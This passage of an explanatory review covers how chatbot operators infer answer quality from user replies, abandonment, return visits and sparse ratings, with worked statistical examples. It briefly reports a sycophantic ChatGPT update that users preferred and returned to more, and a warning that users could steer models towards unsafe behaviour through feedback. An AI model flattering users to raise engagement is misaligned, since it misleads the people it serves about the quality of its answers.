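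GPT-5.1 did only moderately better than guessing, and it did worse when it could also see the response the user was reacting to. With the response visible, it misclassified a message that was just a line of code, sent after an explanation of how to write a search function. The user was satisfied and had moved on, but the model apparently took the change of subject as a sign of annoyance. BERT-small, a much smaller language model, scored about as well from the assistant's response alone as from the user's message, so it got little from the message that it couldn't get from the response.

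The outlier detector, which flags text unlike the rest, improved greatly when it could compare the user's message with their previous one. For example, one dissatisfied user who had asked for an Instagram bio for a watch shop then wrote only "SHORTER", which is easier to recognize as a complaint when read with the earlier request.

These scores may understate what GPT-5.1 can do, because it gives only a yes or no and the measure rewards graded scores. No detector can identify every dissatisfied user from the text, because some simply write their next request without showing annoyance.

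### Early attempts to learn from replies

In 2023, Pang and colleagues tested what happens when a chatbot aims for particular kinds of reply from the user. They trained a program to predict the user's reaction, had Meta's BlenderBot write 20 candidate responses and chose the one with the highest predicted score. Crowdworkers then compared the chosen responses with the ordinary chatbot's. The second column shows the percentage of comparisons that the chosen responses won minus the percentage they lost.

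| Reply the chatbot aimed for | Wins minus losses | Controversial responses | Unfriendly responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary chatbot) | – | 17.0% | 9.0% |
| Any reply at all | −1.0 | 24.5% | 12.5% |
| At least 20 words | +12.0 | 17.0% | 12.5% |
| At least 5 words | +5.0 | 19.0% | 9.5% |
| At least 5 words, not negative | +8.5 | 13.0% | 6.0% |
| At least 5 words, positive | +6.5 | 9.5% | 6.0% |
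| At least 5 words, joyful | +9.5 | 8.5% | 6.0% |

Only the gains from aiming for replies of at least 20 words and from aiming for joyful replies were statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Aiming for long replies produced the biggest gain but also more unfriendly responses, possibly because people write at length when someone provokes them. Aiming for joyful replies halved the share of controversial responses. Pang and colleagues point out that this could also be a drawback if the chatbot avoids serious subjects such as social injustice.

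Most of the new versions also produced more questions. The share of responses that sought information rose from 32.5% to as much as 60%, and some of the questions were off topic. The crowdworkers judged social conversation, so the experiment does not show whether using any of these signals would make answers more correct.

### Training on what users complain about

Sentiment and length show only how the user reacted. Liu and colleagues tested whether developers gain more by using the content of a complaint. They had GPT-4o-mini write new answers to requests where the original answer had drawn negative feedback. It wrote one set from the request alone and another from the request, the original answer and the complaint. They trained two small models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, on each set and scored them on two tests. The tests use different scales, and higher scores are better on both.

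| Trained model and source of conversations | Short questions: request only | Short questions: with complaint | Long questions: request only | Long questions: with complaint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, LMSYS | 6.53 | 6.68 | 28.65 | 24.47 |
| Vicuna, WildChat | 6.38 | 6.86 | 27.97 | 23.38 |
| Mistral, LMSYS | 5.87 | 5.86 | 48.97 | 41.47 |
| Mistral, WildChat | 5.77 | 6.32 | 51.66 | 31.80 |

On MT-Bench, a set of 80 short questions, using the complaints helped in three of the four comparisons. On WildBench, whose questions are longer and more complex, using them lowered the score in all four. Liu and colleagues suggest that users state what they want in WildBench requests, and that a model trained to guess at unstated wishes may follow clear instructions less closely. The high share of refinements among real complaints fits this explanation, because a model that learns from the pasta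 example may start making recipes vegan for people who never asked.

A simpler method, which encouraged responses that drew praise and discouraged those that drew complaints, also had mixed results. With LMSYS conversations, it left Vicuna's score on short questions at 6.09 and lowered its score on long ones from 26.0 to 21.3.

GPT-4 graded both tests, and Don-Yehiya and colleagues argue that language-model judges overlook the improvements that feedback brings. They planted errors in good answers, such as changing a database command to delete all users instead of only inactive ones. Two models then revised the answers, with and without feedback explaining how to fix the error. Gemini 3 Flash corrected 86.3% of the errors without feedback and 95.6% with it, and the much smaller Qwen3-8B improved by over 30 points. In a smaller test, feedback that said only that something was wrong raised the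 rates by about 3 points for Gemini and 10 for Qwen.

Across 1,000 pieces of real feedback, using the feedback raised the share of revisions that resolved the user's complaint from 70% to 89% for Gemini and from 26% to 53% for Qwen. But when only the revision made with feedback resolved the complaint, a stronger model acting as judge chose that revision just 34% of the time for Gemini and 54% for Qwen. Judges seem to have trouble recognizing a fix they could not have found themselves.

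The evidence from the planted errors is much stronger than the evidence from real feedback. A language model judged whether each revision had resolved the problem. Its verdicts agreed well with a human check for planted errors (0.81, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect) but poorly for real complaints (0.24). The test on real complaints also did not account for whether the user was right, so a model that gave in to a mistaken correction would have counted as a success. The models revised their answers without being trained on the feedback, so the result does not contradict the losses on long questions.

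### Tasks where users can see success

The most favourable result comes from a game in which users could hardly be wrong about whether the model had chosen correctly. *Retrospective Learning from Interactions* (Chen, Gul and colleagues, 2024) describes the game, in which a person and a model saw the same ten abstract shapes. The person had to describe three to five of them so that the model would select exactly those, and could see its selection after every message. A reply such as "no, the other one" therefore nearly always followed a real mistake.

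After each round of games, the model's original version read the players' replies and labelled each selection as good or bad. The researchers then trained the model on the good selections. The share of games in which it selected all the right shapes and no others rose from 31% at first to 82% in the sixth round. When the researchers used the original version again in the last round, it still succeeded in only 33% of games, so the improvement did not come from players learning to give better descriptions.

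Human annotators who read the same replies found that fewer than one in ten of the selections labelled good had drawn a negative reaction, so the labels that mattered most were accurate. Versions of the model that also trained on negative replies did worse. A reply such as "no" rules out only one of many possible selections, whereas a detailed complaint about a written answer can show what to change.

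The experiment shows that a model can learn to succeed from follow-up messages when users know the goal and can see the result. This finding may not extend to medical or legal questions, where users often cannot tell whether the answer was right. The training also specialized the model in one game and probably made it somewhat worse at other tasks.

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, trained models on real conversations and checked them with tests that do not depend on the users' opinions. Their method compares how likely the model considers each token of an answer before and after it reads the user's next message:

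*A* = log [ P(token, given the request and the next message) ÷ P(token, given the request alone) ]

Suppose a user asks for a formal email and the draft begins with "Hey". If the model gives "Hey" a probability of 0.20 at first, but 0.05 when the user's reply "make it more professional" is added to its input, *A* is log(0.05 ÷ 0.20), or about −1.4, and training makes the word less likely. If the user's next message asks what 27 times 4 is, the probabilities hardly change and the model learns almost nothing, so the method doesn't need a separate detector to filter out messages that change the subject.

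The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on 14,000 WildChat conversations, chosen either for signs of feedback or at random. They used three tests. IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions, and MMLU-Pro tests knowledge with questions that have known answers. The third is a set of hard prompts, mainly about mathematics and programming, and language models judge the answers.

| Training data | IFEval | MMLU-Pro | Hard prompts |
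|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 83.9 | 62.5 | 14.0 |
| Conversations with signs of feedback | 85.0 | 63.3 | 15.5 |
| Random conversations | 84.5 | 62.4 | 13.4 |

Conversations chosen for signs of feedback improved all three scores slightly, while randomly chosen ones improved only instruction following. The smaller Qwen3-4B lost 1.2 points on the hard prompts even with the chosen conversations. Users therefore seem to teach a model more about what they want than about what is true, which fits the messages they write. Rephrased requests and requests for more are mostly about the task, and only some corrections are about facts.

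The method also depends on how the model responds to the message. If the model accepts a false correction, it will learn from it. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that users could deliberately steer a model towards unsafe behaviour. For programming, developers could guard against false corrections by training on a correction only if the original code fails a test that the corrected code passes. For questions of fact, they would need to check the correction against a reliable source first.

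## Continuing, leaving and coming back

Every conversation ends with a response that the user does not answer, so the developer knows only that the user left. Users may leave or continue after either a good or a bad response.

| | Response met the user's need | Response did not meet it |
|---|---|---|
| User leaves | They got the answer and closed the window | They gave up or tried another product |
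| User continues | They are enjoying the conversation or building on a good answer | They are still trying to get an answer they can use |

A log records whether a user continued, left or came back, but not whether the user was satisfied. Search-engine companies had the same problem long before chatbots became common.

### Searches that end without a click

Someone who searches for the weather can read the forecast on the results page and leave without clicking anything. *Good Abandonment in Mobile and PC Internet Search* (Li, Huffman and Tokuda, 2009) calls this good abandonment, defined as an abandoned search where the results page met the user's need without a click or another search. Search engines used to treat a click on a result as a good sign and the lack of one as a bad sign, so they could misjudge these searches.

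The three researchers, who worked at Google, took random samples of abandoned searches from one week in autumn 2008. They counted a search as abandoned if the user neither clicked nor searched again within 24 hours. For both phones and PCs, they took 400 searches from the United States, 400 from Japan and 1,000 from China. They could not ask users what they had wanted, so they judged from the wording whether an ideal results page could have answered each search. "1 USD in GBP" qualified, but "free ringtones" did not, because the user presumably wanted a download. The table shows the share of abandoned searches that qualified.

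| Country | Phone | PC |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 54.8% | 31.8% |
| China | 49.8% | 23.3% |
| Japan | 32.3% | 19.0% |

These figures are upper limits because they include doubtful cases and searches that Google's page did not answer. When the researchers checked the real pages, they found that these unanswered searches made up about 8% to 15% of each sample. Without them, the page clearly or possibly gave users in the United States what they needed in about 40% to 47% of abandoned searches on phones and 17% to 24% of those on PCs.

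Phones had more good abandonment largely because people used them for simpler questions. In China, weather searches made up 18% of the qualifying searches on phones and under 1% of those on PCs. Li, Huffman and Tokuda warn that the difference does not mean phone results were better. A comparison of abandonment rates on the two devices would partly reflect differences in what people had asked.

*Learning to Account for Good Abandonment in Search Success Metrics* (Khabsa, Crook and colleagues, 2016) still described predicting good abandonment as a hard problem. Predicting it is probably harder for chatbots. On a results page, clicks at least identify some of the users who needed to read further. A chatbot puts its whole answer in the conversation, so satisfied and disappointed users can both leave without doing anything.

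### The bug that improved Bing's figures

Continued use can be just as misleading. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes an experiment at Bing, Microsoft's search engine, in which a bug gave users very poor results. Searches per user rose by over 10% and revenue per user by over 30%. Microsoft's executives wanted to increase Bing's share of all searches and its revenue per search, and by those measures the bug looked like a great success.

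People who did not find what they wanted had to search again. They also clicked on more advertisements, which seemed more relevant next to bad results. Kohavi and colleagues compare this to a shop that raises its prices. The shop earns more at first but loses customers over time.

To find a better measure, they split the number of searches into three parts:

searches per month = users per month × sessions per user × searches per session

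A session starts with a search and ends when the user has been inactive for 30 minutes.

- The number of users cannot show which version is better in an A/B test, because the company decides how many people get each one.
- Fewer searches per session are better if users find what they need sooner, but the number also falls when users give up. Bing should therefore reduce it only if users still complete their tasks.
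- More sessions per user are better, on the assumption that satisfied users come back more often. Bing made this a key part of the criterion it uses to judge experiments.

The following example uses invented monthly figures.

| Version | Sessions per user | Searches per session | Searches per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 10 | 2.0 | 20 |
| Worse results | 10 | 2.2 | 22 |
| Better results | 11 | 1.7 | 18.7 |

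The worst version ranks first by total searches, and the best ranks last. Sessions put the best version first, but the worst ties with the normal one because its users have not yet started to leave.

Sessions are also an imperfect measure of success. If someone gives up and tries the same search again an hour later, Bing counts two sessions. Kohavi and colleagues would have preferred to count tasks per user, but they had no good way to tell where one task ended and another began.

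### Long conversations with different purposes

Long programming conversations with a chatbot often involve fixing bugs. In the 378 conversations that Zhang and colleagues studied, bug fixing made up 11.5% to 15.1% of tasks in conversations of two to four exchanges. Its share rose to 25.5% in conversations of five exchanges and peaked at 71.4% in those of fourteen, although few of the conversations can have been that long. Difficult programs take more exchanges and also tend to have more bugs, so a long conversation does not show that the model did badly given the difficulty of the task.

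Short conversations were not reliably successful either. Some users went back to the same starting point to try different requests, and 30.5% of these conversations ended after two unsatisfactory answers. An operator who treated short conversations as a sign of efficiency would wrongly count these as successes.

*ConDABench* (2025) used a simulated user to compare conversation length with the accuracy of models' answers on data-analysis tasks. Among newer models, the more accurate ones generally needed fewer exchanges. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.5-preview were exceptions: they had high accuracy but much longer conversations. Gemini 1.5 Pro had long conversations and lower accuracy. It often asked the user to clarify what they wanted, but then tended to lose track of important details. Clarifying questions can therefore lengthen a conversation whether or not they improve the answer.

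For emotional support, longer conversations seem to be a good sign. *EmoHarbor* (2026) tested models on simulated users who could leave at any point before a 15-turn limit. Models that gave better support tended to have longer conversations. Simulated users usually left early because the support was not helping, so the researchers treated an early end as a failure. That is reasonable given that real support conversations average 17 to 18 turns, but the result depends on whether simulated users leave when real people would. Longer conversations were not always better, since a turn-by-turn analysis of one model, Doubao-Pro, found that its replies became more repetitive as conversations went on.

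In casual conversation, people sometimes reply because a response has provoked or confused them, so continuing is not a clear sign of enjoyment. When Pang and colleagues set up a chatbot to elicit any reply at all, its responses were more often controversial or unfriendly, and 16.0% were off topic, compared with 11.5% of the ordinary chatbot's. The researchers also could not train a program to predict effectively how many more messages a user would send.

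Some assistants work best when the user does not have to talk to them. *Measuring "Success" In the Transition from Pre- to Post-LLM Conversational Agents* (2026) describes a project with older adults in which researchers had measured success by counting interactions. During setup, one participant asked, "Do I have to do anything or will it just work?" If the system gives a reminder without being asked, the user has less reason to speak to it, so good service can lower the count. The researchers are now considering whether overall satisfaction would be a better measure. OpenAI makes a similar point about ChatGPT Agent, which can book a doctor's appointment while the user does something else.

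### Why return is a better sign than length

A struggling user may send more messages, but the struggle gives them a reason not to come back later. By the time they decide whether to return, they may also know whether the answer worked.

The delay before measuring retention matters because users can judge some answers sooner than others. Han and colleagues measured retention over days 8 to 14, which gives users enough time to run some code or receive a parcel, but not to learn whether a pension plan was sound.

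In *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) compared how often people returned to a chatbot with how often it completed their tasks. They studied 11,905 people who appeared to be new users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot between April and September 2024. A language model read their 812,650 conversations and judged whether the chatbot had completed the user's main task in each one. The completion rate was higher for people active on at least 26 days than for those active on ten days or fewer, and the table shows by how much.

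| Type of task | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Summarizing | +19.3 |
| Translating or converting | +15.1 |
| Exploring a topic without a fixed goal | +12.8 |
| Analysis | +7.9 |
| Gathering information | +7.5 |
| Writing text | +4.6 |
| Looking up a fact | +3.6 |
| Finding a website | −4.8 |

Frequent users had more success with most kinds of task, which is consistent with people returning to a product that works for them. But they were already more successful in their first conversations, and completion rates for the same people rose by at most about 2% over time. They also wrote more complex messages and used the chatbot more for professional work. Differences in success between frequent and occasional users therefore reflect differences between the people as much as the quality of the chatbot's answers.

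Frequent users also sent more messages per conversation. Across these users, longer conversations went with more completed tasks, the opposite of what the programming conversations would suggest. This is probably because frequent users took on more complex work and were better at getting it done.

The completion labels are also weak evidence. Two people who judged the same conversations agreed only 62% of the time, which scores 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. In WildChat, another dataset in the study, many conversations that the model labelled incomplete had no clear task. In some, the user wrote only "Hi". Frequent users may therefore appear more successful partly because they make clearer requests.

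An A/B test assigns users to versions at random, so each version gets a similar mix of frequent and occasional users. That mix can change from one month to the next, so if more users return after an update, the product may have attracted people who were more likely to return anyway. On Copilot, people who joined later behaved differently from those who joined earlier, and this explained most of the changes in overall use.

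Even an A/B test can miss a drop in quality if people keep using a product out of habit. A longer test gives them time to change their habits, but it may not make the result more precise. Kohavi and colleagues found that the uncertainty in several of Bing's key measures did not shrink as an experiment went on, so an operator may need more users as well as more time.

Independent researchers have little public data for checking whether users who succeed at their tasks are more likely to return. WildChat identifies people only by a coded internet address, so one person may appear as several users, or several people as one. Task completion in WildChat rose with activity only among people active on five days or fewer. WildChat's users also most resemble Copilot's most active users, so Hicke and Tomlinson caution against using them to represent ordinary users.

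### Habit, lack of alternatives and attachment

Hicke and Tomlinson found that the kinds of task individual users brought and the subjects they discussed stayed fairly stable over the months studied, and that users tried fewer different ones over time. Someone who asks a chatbot to polish an email every morning may keep doing so without checking whether another product would do it better. They may also never try the tasks where the chatbot is weak, so their return may be poor evidence of its quality on other tasks.

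Return visits are also less informative when people have no alternative. Bing's reasoning relies on dissatisfied users being able to switch to a competitor. An employee whose company provides only one assistant may have to use it even if it is poor. In customer service, coming back can be a sign of failure, because a customer whose refund has not arrived has to contact the shop again.

Some people return because they are attached to a chatbot. When OpenAI decided to retire GPT-4o in February 2026, 0.1% of ChatGPT users still used it every day, which Fortune (2026) estimated could be about 100,000 people. Many protested, partly because they found the newer model's personality cold. Their loyalty shows that they valued something about GPT-4o, but it doesn't show that its answers were more accurate or better for them.

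Attachment and flattery can affect return rates enough to mislead an A/B test. For *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. By April 2025, the rate at which users returned daily or weekly had become an important measure at the company. Four employees said that users in the A/B tests preferred the sycophantic update's responses and were also more likely to come back to it daily. The return rate was not an independent check on the users' preferences, since the same flattery could have improved both.

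An average can also hide differences in how often people come back. Suppose an operator gives two versions to 1,000 people each and counts the days they use them in the following week. With version A, everyone returns on three days. With version B, 900 people return on 2.7 days on average and the other 100 on six, for an overall average of 3.03. B has the higher average even though 90% of its users return less often than A's users do. The operator needs to examine the 100 heavy users separately, especially since a month-long study by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found the worst mental and social outcomes among the people who used ChatGPT most.

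### Time spent and daily use at OpenAI

In August 2025, OpenAI said that it cared more about finished tasks than about time spent or clicks, and it began reminding people to take breaks during long sessions. The company defends measuring whether people return, saying this shows that ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to". It also argues that people who get real help will want to subscribe for the long term, so its interests match theirs.

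Advertising gives OpenAI another source of revenue. *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) announced that OpenAI would test advertisements below answers in the United States, for users of the free version and the cheapest subscription. The company said that advertisements would not influence the answers, and it promised to put users' trust ahead of revenue and not to optimize for time spent in ChatGPT. Still, each additional answer is another place for an advertisement, so a change that forced people to ask again could raise revenue for a while, as the bug did at Bing.

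The promise about time spent does not stop OpenAI from pursuing more frequent use. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told employees that the new, safer version was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. That same month, psychiatrists at Stanford University and the organization Common Sense Media compared GPT-5 with GPT-4o and found GPT-5 better at detecting mental health problems. Experts can therefore consider a model an improvement while its developer worries that users find it less appealing.

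A count of daily users includes both people with a new task and people still trying to finish yesterday's. Operators could learn more from return visits by recording whether each user came back for a new task or the same one, and checking whether the earlier task had succeeded. They could also ask a random sample of people who stopped using the product whether they had finished what they needed to do, found something better or given up.

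## Who reacts and who stays silent

On most chatbots, users rate very few responses. A few thousand ratings would be enough to estimate the average closely if the users who rate had the same opinions as those who don't. But the two groups can differ, and collecting more ratings from the same kind of people does not remove the resulting bias.

Some people never rate responses, and some tasks leave people little time or reason to do so, so ratings overrepresent some users and some kinds of work. Even users who do rate react to only some of the responses they see, and they are unlikely to choose those at random.

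### How many responses get a rating

Published rates for chatbots mostly lie between the 0.1% of messages that draw a heart at Meta and a few percent.

| System | Kind of feedback | How often users gave it |
|---|---|---|
| Cider Chat, Google's internal coding assistant | Thumbs-up or thumbs-down | 0.6% of responses, 2% of conversations |
| Asta, AI tools for scientific research | Thumbs-up or thumbs-down | Under 2% of reports |
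| ChatGPT, in a collection of shared conversations | Comments in the user's messages | 3.8% of conversations |
| An assistant for clinical genomics | Feedback on each completed analysis | 96 submissions for 111 conversations |

The Cider Chat figures come from *Reading Between the Lines*, which followed 372 regular users for nine weeks in 2025. The same 200 or so ratings amount to 0.6% of responses or 2% of conversations, so a feedback rate is hard to interpret unless it specifies which is being counted. The Asta figure comes from *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools* (2026).

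*Feedback by Design* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites the ChatGPT figure, which covers about a million conversations. That figure is far lower than the share Liu and colleagues found when they labelled conversations by hand and counted every rephrased request as feedback. A program identified the feedback in the larger ChatGPT collection, and many of its users may never have written a second message.

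Feedback rates can be high. *Advancing Clinical Genomic Analysis with a Skill-Centred Agent* (2026) reports on 11 people who tried the genomics assistant in their work, and even the least responsive gave feedback 6 times over 9 conversations. But they were taking part in a study and presumably knew that the researchers wanted their opinions.

### Why users stay silent

Sharma, Zhang and colleagues interviewed 16 people about what they do when a chatbot goes wrong. The five who had little experience using chatbots for complex tasks commonly gave up when a conversation went badly. Some of them had not known that they could give feedback, and one pointed out that ChatGPT had never prompted them for it. When inexperienced users behave this way, a product's ratings will mostly reflect the opinions of experienced users.

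The 11 experienced users knew they could give feedback but often found it easier not to. Many repeated or reworded the request. If that failed, they started a new conversation, tried another company's model or did the work themselves. One stopped giving feedback after the model got basic things wrong more than twice, and another abandoned a task after 15 to 20 minutes without success. Several found it hard to explain what was wrong with an answer.

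Some of the worst failures may therefore leave no rating. Satisfied users often say nothing either. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) found positive feedback in only 1.25% of user messages, and attributes this to users ending the conversation once they have what they need. Sixteen volunteers are too few to show whether silence more often follows a failure or a good response.

A product's design also affects how much feedback people give. In a second study, Sharma, Zhang and colleagues had 20 people use both ChatGPT and a version with added features for giving feedback. The participants gave feedback more often and in more detail with the added features. If an operator redesigns the rating buttons, the scores may therefore change because different people have started to rate.

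Few published studies compare chatbot raters with other users. On Asta, people who clicked a link in a report were more likely to come back than people who gave a thumbs-up. Its developers chose clicks as their measure of success, partly because people clicked links on at least 15% of one tool's reports. Clicks may represent users better than ratings do, but they were only loosely related to quality. For another Asta tool, the average click rate was 5.5% on reports that a language model judged good and 3.8% on those it judged poor.

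The mix of raters also changes as people leave. At Google, developers whose messages were more negative in the first four weeks were slightly less likely to use Cider Chat in the next four (a correlation of 0.15 between sentiment and return). If unhappy users leave, the average rating can rise even if the product hasn't improved.

### Why strong opinions are over-represented

Online reviews tend to be extreme partly because people choose which experiences to review. In *The polarity of online reviews*, Schoenmueller, Netzer and Stahl (2020) analyzed more than 280 million reviews from 25 platforms. On most platforms, the majority of reviews were very positive, some were very negative and few were in between. This pattern was weaker on platforms where people reviewed many products. In an experiment, people who had to review the last product they had used gave less extreme reviews than people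 who could choose the product.

The usual explanation is that people get more satisfaction from sharing a strong opinion. Brandes, Godes and Mayzlin (2019), in *Extremity Bias in Online Reviews*, propose that people also forget ordinary experiences sooner. In their model, a customer who has not yet posted a review does so with probability *r* each day. If they don't, they forget about the experience with probability φ and never post. Adding up the chances over all days gives

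share who ever post = *r* ÷ [1 − (1 − *r*)(1 − φ)]

Suppose every customer has a 5% chance of posting about an experience each day until they post or forget it. Each day, 5% of those with an extreme experience forget it, compared with 30% of those with a moderate one. About 51% of customers with extreme experiences will eventually post, but only 15% of those with moderate ones, although both groups are equally willing to post while they remember.

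Brandes and colleagues tested this explanation on a European travel website that emailed customers a reminder to review their hotel. They randomly varied whether the email arrived one, two, five or nine days after the trip. They then compared customers who had received the reminder with customers who were the same number of days past their trips but had not yet received it. Those who had received it wrote 10% fewer extreme reviews. This supports the idea that the email reminded people of ordinary stays they would otherwise have forgotten.

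The satisfaction of sharing a strong opinion probably matters too. Brandes and colleagues cite an experiment at Airbnb in which reviews were less extreme when the reminder also offered a $25 coupon. For chatbots, effort is probably more important than memory, because the rating button appears next to the response. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons also have no middle option for a user who finds an answer merely adequate.

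### When a missing rating depends on the opinion

Whether an operator can correct for silence depends on its cause. Let *Y* be the user's opinion of a response and *X* everything the operator can see about it, such as the topic. Statisticians distinguish three cases:

- Ratings are missing completely at random if every response has the same chance of getting one.
- They are missing at random if the chance depends on *X*, but not on *Y* among responses with the same *X*. For example, programmers may rate more often than travellers, while happy and unhappy programmers rate equally often.
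- They are missing not at random if the chance depends on *Y* even among responses with the same *X*, as when unhappy programmers rate more often than happy ones.

In *Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption*, Marlin, Zemel and colleagues (2012) looked for the third case by asking 5,400 listeners to Yahoo's internet radio service how often they rated songs they hated, loved or felt neutral about.

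| Opinion of the song | Hate | Don't like | Neutral | Like | Love |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listeners who rate such songs "very often" | 77.6% | 64.2% | 36.5% | 72.6% | 93.9% |

About 65% of the listeners said their opinion of a song affected whether they rated it. The listeners also rated ten songs the researchers had picked at random, and gave far fewer scores of four or five stars than in their normal use of the service. Some of this difference arose because listeners could normally influence what their station played, so they heard more songs they liked. But when the same person had rated the same song in both settings, the two scores usually agreed, which suggests that the averages differed mainly because the songs were different.

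A developer who ignores this problem may also miss it in testing. In *Collaborative Prediction and Ranking with Non-Random Missing Data*, Marlin and Zemel (2009) compared programs that predict song ratings, using the same listeners throughout. Programs that allowed for the link between what listeners think of a song and whether they rate it made better predictions for randomly chosen songs. An otherwise similar program that ignored the link did better on songs that listeners had chosen to rate. A developer who tested only on those volunteered ratings would have chosen the program that did worse on randomly chosen songs.

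The same kind of selection can distort a chatbot's approval rate. Suppose 80% of its 10,000 responses are good. Users give a thumbs-up to 1% of the good responses and a thumbs-down to 0.1%. For bad responses, the rates are 0.3% and 3%.

| | Good responses | Bad responses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up | 80 | 6 | 86 |
| Thumbs-down | 8 | 60 | 68 |
| No rating | 7,912 | 1,934 | 9,846 |
| Total | 8,000 | 2,000 | 10,000 |

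Only 56% of the ratings are positive, although 80% of the responses are good. If a more expressive group of users then gives a thumbs-up to 2% of the good responses, the positive share rises to 71% (166 of 234 ratings) with no change in quality. If the share of good responses also fell to 70%, the positive share would still be 61%, so the operator would see better ratings than the original 56% even though quality had dropped.

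*Who's in Charge?* (2026) provides real figures from Anthropic's Claude. Of the ratings sampled in October 2024, 75.7% were positive. To see how little this reveals about all users, assume that satisfied raters always press thumbs-up and dissatisfied ones thumbs-down. Then

odds that a user is satisfied = odds that a rating is positive × (rating rate of dissatisfied users ÷ rating rate of satisfied users)

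If satisfied and dissatisfied users rate equally often, 75.7% of users are satisfied. The figure is 90% if dissatisfied users rate three times as often as satisfied users, and 51% if satisfied users rate three times as often as dissatisfied users.

The positive share fell to 73.4% in November. *Who's in Charge?* warns that raters are a self-selected group, but treats trends in their ratings as informative. Those trends are informative only if rating habits stay the same. If users gave 11% fewer thumbs-ups and the same number of thumbs-downs, the positive share would fall by the same amount without any change in satisfaction.

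A/B tests have this problem too, because two similar groups of users can still differ in who rates. If one version's friendlier tone makes satisfied users more likely to rate it, its approval rate rises even if no more users are satisfied.

### Weighting the ratings

When the chance of a rating depends only on things the operator can see, the operator can correct for it by giving rarely rated cases more weight. Inverse propensity weighting divides each rating by its propensity, which is the chance that the operator would observe it:

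estimated average = (1/*N*) × Σ (*y*ᵢ ÷ *p*ᵢ)

The sum covers only the rated responses, but *N* counts all responses, rated or not. The rating *y*ᵢ is 1 or 0, and *p*ᵢ is the response's propensity, which is its chance of being rated. A rated response with a propensity of 1% counts as 100 responses, because about 99 similar ones went unrated.

For example, suppose a chatbot gives 5,000 answers about programming and 5,000 about travel. Users like 90% of the programming answers but rate only 4% of them. They like 60% of the travel answers but rate only 1%.

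| Topic | Ratings | Positive ratings | Chance of a rating | Estimated number liked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 200 | 180 | 0.04 | 180 ÷ 0.04 = 4,500 |
| Travel | 50 | 30 | 0.01 | 30 ÷ 0.01 = 3,000 |
| Total | 250 | 210 | – | 7,500 |

The plain average is 84% (210 of 250), while the weighted estimate is the correct 75%.

In *Recommendations as Treatments* (2016), Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues tested the method on a partly artificial set of film ratings that contained every user's score for every film. They revealed about 5% of the scores, with high scores more likely to appear, and measured the average error of several sets of predictions.

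| Flaw in the predictions | True error (stars) | Plain average of visible errors | Weighted estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five stars for some one-star films | 0.102 | 0.011 | 0.102 |
| Five stars for some four-star films | 0.026 | 0.173 | 0.026 |

The plain average made the worse predictions look better because few one-star scores were visible. Weighting recovered the true errors, but the researchers had set the propensities themselves and so knew them exactly, while a chatbot operator has to estimate them. *Bias and Debias in Recommender System* (2020), a survey of such methods, warns that the results are reliably unbiased only if the propensities are right, and describes checking them in complex settings as an unsolved problem.

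In the thumbs-up example, weighting by topic would not help if all 10,000 responses were about one topic. Each response would seem to have the same 1.54% chance of a rating, so the weighted share would still be 56% positive. In fact, users rated 1.1% of the good responses and 3.3% of the bad ones. To calculate those rates, the operator would need to know how many of the unrated responses were good, which is what they are trying to find out.

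*Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026) proposes a method that groups chatbot conversations by topic, estimates quality within each group and weights the groups by their share of all conversations. The paper starts from the premise that dissatisfied users are more likely to give feedback, but its method assumes that good and bad responses on the same topic are equally likely to get it. The method can therefore correct for users complaining more about difficult topics, but not for users complaining more because the answer was bad.

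Weighting also requires every response to have some chance of being rated. Users who don't know they can rate responses won't do so, and no weight can represent them. Very small chances make the results unreliable. If one kind of response has a 0.1% chance of being rated, each rating counts as 1,000 responses, so a few unusual users can change the result.

### Asking users at random

An operator can reduce selection bias by asking users in randomly chosen conversations for a rating. This reaches people who would never have looked for the feedback button and people with no strong opinion, but many will ignore the request.

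Suppose an operator asks 1,000 randomly chosen users for a rating, and 800 of them are satisfied. If 30% of the satisfied users and 45% of the others reply, the operator gets 240 positive and 90 negative ratings. That makes 73% of the ratings positive, which is much closer to the true 80% than the 56% from volunteered ratings in the earlier example.

But the operator does not know how the other 670 people felt. If all of them were satisfied, the true share would be 91%, and if none were, it would be 24%. This range is always as wide as the share of people who did not reply. With a response rate of 86.5%, as in the genomics study, it would be only 13.5 percentage points wide. Operators can therefore learn more by asking a few hundred people and following up with those who don't reply than by asking a million people once.

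People who reply may also be too generous. In *Understand User Opinions of Large Language Models* (2025), a language model interviewed people just after they had used a chatbot. When it asked for a score, many gave 5, the top score. A program also derived scores from the same people's interview answers. These were more spread out, and a substantial share were 1 or 2. The program may have been too harsh, but the difference suggests that a single question can miss complaints that come out in an interview.

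### Combining cheap scores with expert checks

Operators can avoid relying on users' willingness to reply by choosing responses at random and having experts check them. Experts are expensive, so the sample is usually small. Prediction-powered inference combines it with a cheap score that is available for every response, such as a language model's verdict:

estimate = (1/*N*) × Σ *f*ᵢ + (1/*n*) × Σ (*y*ⱼ − *f*ⱼ)

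Here *f* is the non-expert score and *y* is the expert's. The first part is the average non-expert score over all *N* responses. The second part, which corrects the first, is the average difference between the two scores over the *n* responses that experts checked.

Suppose a language model approves 85% of 10,000 responses, and experts check 400 chosen at random.

| | Model approved | Model rejected | Total |
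|---|---|---|---|
| Experts: good | 320 | 4 | 324 |
| Experts: bad | 24 | 52 | 76 |
| Total | 344 | 56 | 400 |

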